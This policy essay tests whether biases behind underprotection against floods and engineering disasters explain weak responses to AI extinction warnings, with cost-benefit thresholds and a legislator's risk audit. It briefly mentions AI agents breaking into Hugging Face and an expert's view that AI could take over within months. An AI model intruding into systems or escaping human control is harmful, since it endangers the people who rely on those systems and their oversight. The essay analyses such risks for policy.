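Evan Hubinger's estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from AI is about 200 times the superforecasters'. Flood insurers never face a gap that wide, so anyone who uses floods to explain the response to AI warnings has to show that the comparison holds. The argument has five steps:

1. People, firms and governments often protect themselves too little against rare disasters, even after credible warnings.
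2. Known biases and incentives explain why.
3. The same biases and incentives affect people who hear warnings of an AI catastrophe.
4. The weak response to those warnings is therefore neglect.
5. Measures that raised protection against natural disasters should therefore help with AI too.

### Testing the argument

People underprotect themselves against disasters, though less uniformly than the famous cases suggest. In high-risk American flood zones, 48% of households have flood insurance, and for some of the rest it would cost more than it is worth.

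The explanations work better for groups than for individuals. Defaults, premiums and house prices all changed how many households had insurance, but seventeen models of people's attitudes to risk were poor at predicting who would buy it. Researchers will therefore struggle to explain why a particular senator doesn't act on warnings about AI.

Only some of the causes apply to AI. Losses that fall on other people matter more for AI than for floods, because no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Fear of blame was found among AI researchers as well as the general public. But the polls suggest that few Americans treat the danger as zero, and the warnings of September 2026 are too recent to have been forgotten.

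The comparison is weakest where it moves from the causes of neglect to the claim that a sound warning is being neglected. A bias can explain why someone doubts a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is right. Suppose governments respond weakly to 90% of sound warnings about unprecedented disasters and to 95% of unsound ones. An observer could then infer almost nothing from a weak response about whether the warning was sound.

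Whether people are neglecting a warning depends on what they themselves believe and want. The AI companies and members of Congress who accept the danger but haven't acted are neglecting it, unlike someone who has examined the evidence and has good reasons to find it unconvincing.

Whether a remedy carries over from natural disasters to AI depends on which cause of inaction it addresses. Making flood insurance the default helps homeowners who want it but haven't got round to buying it, but a default won't change the mind of a president who thinks the danger doesn't exist.

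### The case for discounting the warnings

The most careful sceptics, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify any probability of extinction from AI, so a government shouldn't use one as grounds for restricting people's freedom.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened, and substitute cases such as animal extinctions reveal little about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence. Another way is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for technology and politics.

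That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero.

It is hard to tell from forecasters' records which one to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a standard scoring rule.

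That figure overstates the problem. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or a little over 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Somebody could run that contest, but skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies might not carry over to superintelligence.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

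Failed prophecies of doom, some of them by scientists, are another reason for doubt. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did kill millions, but far fewer than he predicted. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* compares such environmental forecasts to religious prophecy, except that they start from scientific models. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of mass death, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a forecast of extinction that came true.

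Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think it would probably make extinction more likely. This last claim is awkward for them because it is also a judgement about an unprecedented danger.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Their position has since moved closer in some respects to that of people who warn of catastrophe. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect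 of AI automating AI research. In their first tests of this, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

Narayanan has also argued that a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human oversight would be a better target for regulation than computing thresholds. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) includes preventing unmonitored self-improvement among its measures, along with independent audits and keeping AI from running critical systems on its own. So a government can follow the sceptics' advice and still guard against some of the dangers others warn about.

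### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price replies to the sceptics in *Big bang, low bar* with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. The day before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers.

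NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic shuttle failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers were much closer. Like people estimating AI risk, the engineers had no large statistical record to draw on. Price concludes that AI estimates differ from theirs only in degree, and that anyone who can't avoid a choice has to use rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

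The difference in degree is large, though. Engineers had already seen damaged seals on earlier flights, whereas nobody has examined a superintelligence.

Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude ceiling on the risk that people should accept from AI. It isn't clear what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. But even if the superforecasters' 0.38% were spread over 1,000 model releases, the risk from each release would be 38 times that ceiling.

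Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because a wrong dismissal could be fatal, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who would restrict others' freedom. Which of them is right depends on the measure being proposed.

At $10 million a life, saving the 340 million people in the US is worth $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose independent testing of AI costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly risk of extinction by a tenth. It is worth the money if the risk is above

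$1 billion / (0.1 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 1 in 340,000 a year

The superforecasters' figure of 1 in 20,000 and Hubinger's of 1 in 100 both clear that easily. Now suppose that halting AI development costs $1 trillion a year and halves the risk. The risk would have to be above

$1 trillion / (0.5 × $3.4 quadrillion) ≈ 1 in 1,700 a year

Hubinger's estimate is still above the threshold, but the superforecasters' isn't. The costs and effects are invented, but they show why unreliable probabilities are a serious objection to a halt but not to testing.

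Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for risks that nobody can quantify at all. It gives each option a score of

α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

where α, between 0 and 1, is the decision-maker's degree of caution. For AI, the answer depends heavily on which worst cases people admit. If they think a national pause could also end in extinction, because a rival country would build the system anyway, the worst cases cancel out and the option with the better best case wins.

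### Pascal's mugging

A rule that tiny probabilities matter whenever the loss is big enough might justify anything, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, a stranger demands a pedestrian's wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if the pedestrian refuses. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can raise the number of deaths until the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. By the same reasoning, a story about a large enough catastrophe could justify stopping any new technology.

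Price answers that people should rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Recent claims support the second point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

A mugger can claim a 10% chance of carrying out his threat as easily as a tiny one, so a high number doesn't by itself make a warning credible. The evidence behind the number matters more. If the mugger makes a bigger threat without offering new evidence, the pedestrian should believe him less. AI researchers, by contrast, can point to experiments that others can repeat.

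The loss from AI also can't exceed 8 billion lives if only people alive today count. Pascal's mugging becomes a problem again if people include everyone who might live in future generations, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance could then outweigh everything else. Governments can justify testing AI systems without counting those future lives.

### What the experts disagree about

Discounting a warning because experts disagree is more reasonable if nothing could settle the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and in 82% of the 9,182 pairs the two conclusions contradicted each other. The two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values or present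 facts.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Time will settle the disagreement about speed, but the one about recovery is harder to settle because the decisive test might be a catastrophe.

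Podcast guests don't represent the whole field, and the language models had to supply premises that speakers left unstated. Still, the results fit the philosopher Williams's (2026) argument in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Williams argues that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take seriously the belief that superintelligence is close, so sceptics can't dismiss it as the talk of charlatans.

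### A hazard that people build and want

AI companies profit from the hazard they warn about, whereas nobody profits from producing hurricanes, so accidents with other technologies are a closer comparison than natural disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) argues that AI is not exceptional among engineered hazards. Before disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl, people knew about the hazards, but organisations failed to act on them for social and economic reasons, including constant rush, rewards for growth and a dislike of bad news. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, it changed the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later.

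Kroll and colleagues also describe a remedy that software companies already use. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and if it exceeds that limit, they delay new features. Managers can override the limit, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. This works mainly because leaders have committed in advance to putting a reputation for reliability ahead of releasing features quickly. Where safety isn't profitable, Kroll and colleagues think that commitment has to come from regulators and outside pressure.

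They reject talk of existential risk because they think it draws attention away from how real systems cause harm. But if the danger of extinction is real, their account of why organisations ignore known hazards applies to it as well. Their evidence has the same gap as the books about ignored warnings, because they chose cases that ended badly and nobody has counted the engineers who objected before flights that went fine.

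AI also brings benefits that a flood doesn't. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 600,000 more deaths. The delay would save more lives than were lost only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points (600,000 / 8 billion). That is a small reduction, but a delay that let a more reckless developer take the lead wouldn't achieve it.

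The hazard from AI also changes every year, so reassuring forecasts go out of date as quickly as alarming ones. A flood map made in 2022 is still useful, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament had not seen the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Galveston built a seawall after the hurricane of 1900, but nobody would be left to take precautions after human extinction. In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) considers this inability to learn from experience a better reason for acting early than uncertainty.

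CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, contrasts rare catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. It explains that societies can overcome tragedies of the commons by learning to act together, but rare catastrophes give them no practice. Past examples don't come to mind, concern doesn't keep pace with the number of victims, and the law can't deter anyone by threatening punishment after a disaster that nobody survives. This argument applies to extinction and to a permanent loss of control, but people could learn a great deal from a smaller AI disaster.

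Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks. American polls on AI don't show that pattern, so public indifference can't be the main obstacle.

People who accept the danger might still underinvest, according to Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their economic model, a family of constant size multiplies the value of a benefit t years away by

(1 − M)^t

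where M is the yearly chance of extinction. If M is 0.1%, a benefit 30 years away keeps 97% of its value, but at 1% it keeps only 74%. Parents can hope that their children will outlive them, but extinction leaves no descendants. A higher M therefore makes people less patient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe would lower M. This exception is large because few people would pay for a measure they expected to fail. The rest of the paradox depends on the risk being permanent. In the model, the expected future is worth 1/M years of life at today's standard. Cutting M by a tenth adds about 11 years if M starts at 1%, but only 1.1 years if it starts at 10%.

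The result reverses if people can remove the danger permanently. Removing a one-off 10% chance of extinction is worth ten times as much as removing a one-off 1% chance. So if people need to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence only once, believing the risk is higher should make them more willing to pay for a solution. Growiec and Prettner studied a model, not people's behaviour, so the idea that this kind of impatience holds back spending on AI safety remains a guess.

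### The danger of overreacting

Fear can also make people protect themselves too much, or in the wrong way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reactions that depend on how bad an outcome would be and hardly on how likely it is. He cites a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a $20 fine, the median participant would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%.

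Fukushima shows how caution can also cause harm. TEPCO built no seawall before the tsunami, and afterwards Japan shut down all its reactors, including the undamaged ones. Electricity became more expensive, so people heated their homes less. In 2019 the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this caused at least 1,280 deaths in Japan's largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Nobody died of acute radiation from the accident. Whether the shutdown was an overreaction depends on how likely another meltdown was, but the harm it caused was much less visible than the accident.

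Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades* describes how alarm can reinforce itself until public pressure produces harmful rules. It proposes shielding civil servants from sudden public demands and giving people an accessible scientific database about risks. Governments can act fast on AI, but speed is useful only if officials have picked the right danger. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled them for every customer within hours.

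### A behavioural risk audit for a legislator

Kunreuther and Meyer designed the behavioural risk audit to work with people's biases instead of trying to remove them. It has five steps: specify the hazard and the decision-maker, work out how each bias would affect decisions, identify which protective measures would be missing as a result, find remedies, and rank them.

Suppose the decision-maker is a member of the US House who sits on a committee that handles AI bills, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% over 20 years, and has so far done nothing about it. The table covers the three middle steps.

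| Bias | How it might show | Missing protection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Looks no further than the 2028 election | Safety institutes can't plan beyond a year | Fund them for several years |
| Amnesia | Loses interest as the Hugging Face breach recedes | The bill dies in committee | Set dates for hearings and votes now |
| Optimism | Assumes the companies would catch a dangerous model | Nobody else checks | Require independent tests |
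| Inertia | Waits for more evidence | Companies release models unless someone objects | Write in stricter safeguards that start when a model fails a test |
| Simplification | Thinks only of the low probability, or only of the worst case | Supports nothing, or only a total ban | Cost each measure at several probabilities |
| Herding | Waits for party leaders to move | No bill has enough support | Recruit sponsors from both parties first |

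The legislator could give priority to remedies that make sense at both high and low estimates of the risk. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper by the research institute RAND that takes this approach. The paper recommends spending now on regulators' expertise, emergency plans and ways to verify international agreements, because nobody knows how AI will develop.

Automatic safeguards should come next, because a second law may pass too late. Dario Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules as evidence builds. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves little time to pass a second law.

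The audit starts from the assumption that bias is making the legislator do too little. It has no step for considering incentives, such as campaign money or jobs in the legislator's district, or for asking whether the legislator's doubts are justified. A careful legislator would also ask how each bias could lead to overreaction, such as copying colleagues who want a ban a week after a frightening incident.

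### How strong the evidence is

In this table, "strong" means at least one large study of real behaviour or losses supports the point. "Moderate" means experiments with small or imaginary stakes support it, and "weak" means the results are few, conflicting or negative.

| | Evidence for disasters | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes** | | |
| Losses that fall on others | Strong, but the measured effect on flood insurance is small | Untested, though no company could pay for a catastrophe |
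| Forgetting | Strong: insurance returns to normal within nine years of a flood | Untested: the main warnings are too recent |
| Inertia | Strong: most people keep the car insurance they start with | Untested: companies have more reason to opt out |
| Fear of blame for warning | Moderate: people prefer to warn anonymously | Moderate: AI researchers answered in a similar way |
| Near misses that reassure | Moderate: past escapes make people take more risks | Weak: the Hugging Face breach mostly caused alarm |
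| Threshold of concern | Moderate: a minority bid nothing for insurance | Weak: most Americans say they are worried |
| Short horizons | Weak: lack of cash can look the same | Untested |
| Copying others | Weak: neighbours may simply share a river | Weak: competition explains the same behaviour |
| **Remedies** | | |
| Binding standards | Strong: a building code cut wind losses by up to 72% | Untested |
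| Protection by default | Strong: take-up of an add-on rose from 12% to 35% | Untested: would depend on enforcement |
| Prices that match the risk | Strong evidence of a drawback: up to 13% fewer existing policies | Untested: estimates of the risk differ 200-fold |
| Stating the risk over many years | Moderate: 5.7 points more buyers in flood-prone counties | Untested: warners already use ten-year figures |
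| Long-term contracts | Moderate: the share insured rose from 62% to 73% | Weak: companies have loosened their own commitments |
| Bundling rare risks with common ones | Weak: no rise in demand | Untested |
| Telling people what others do | Weak: no detectable effect | Untested |
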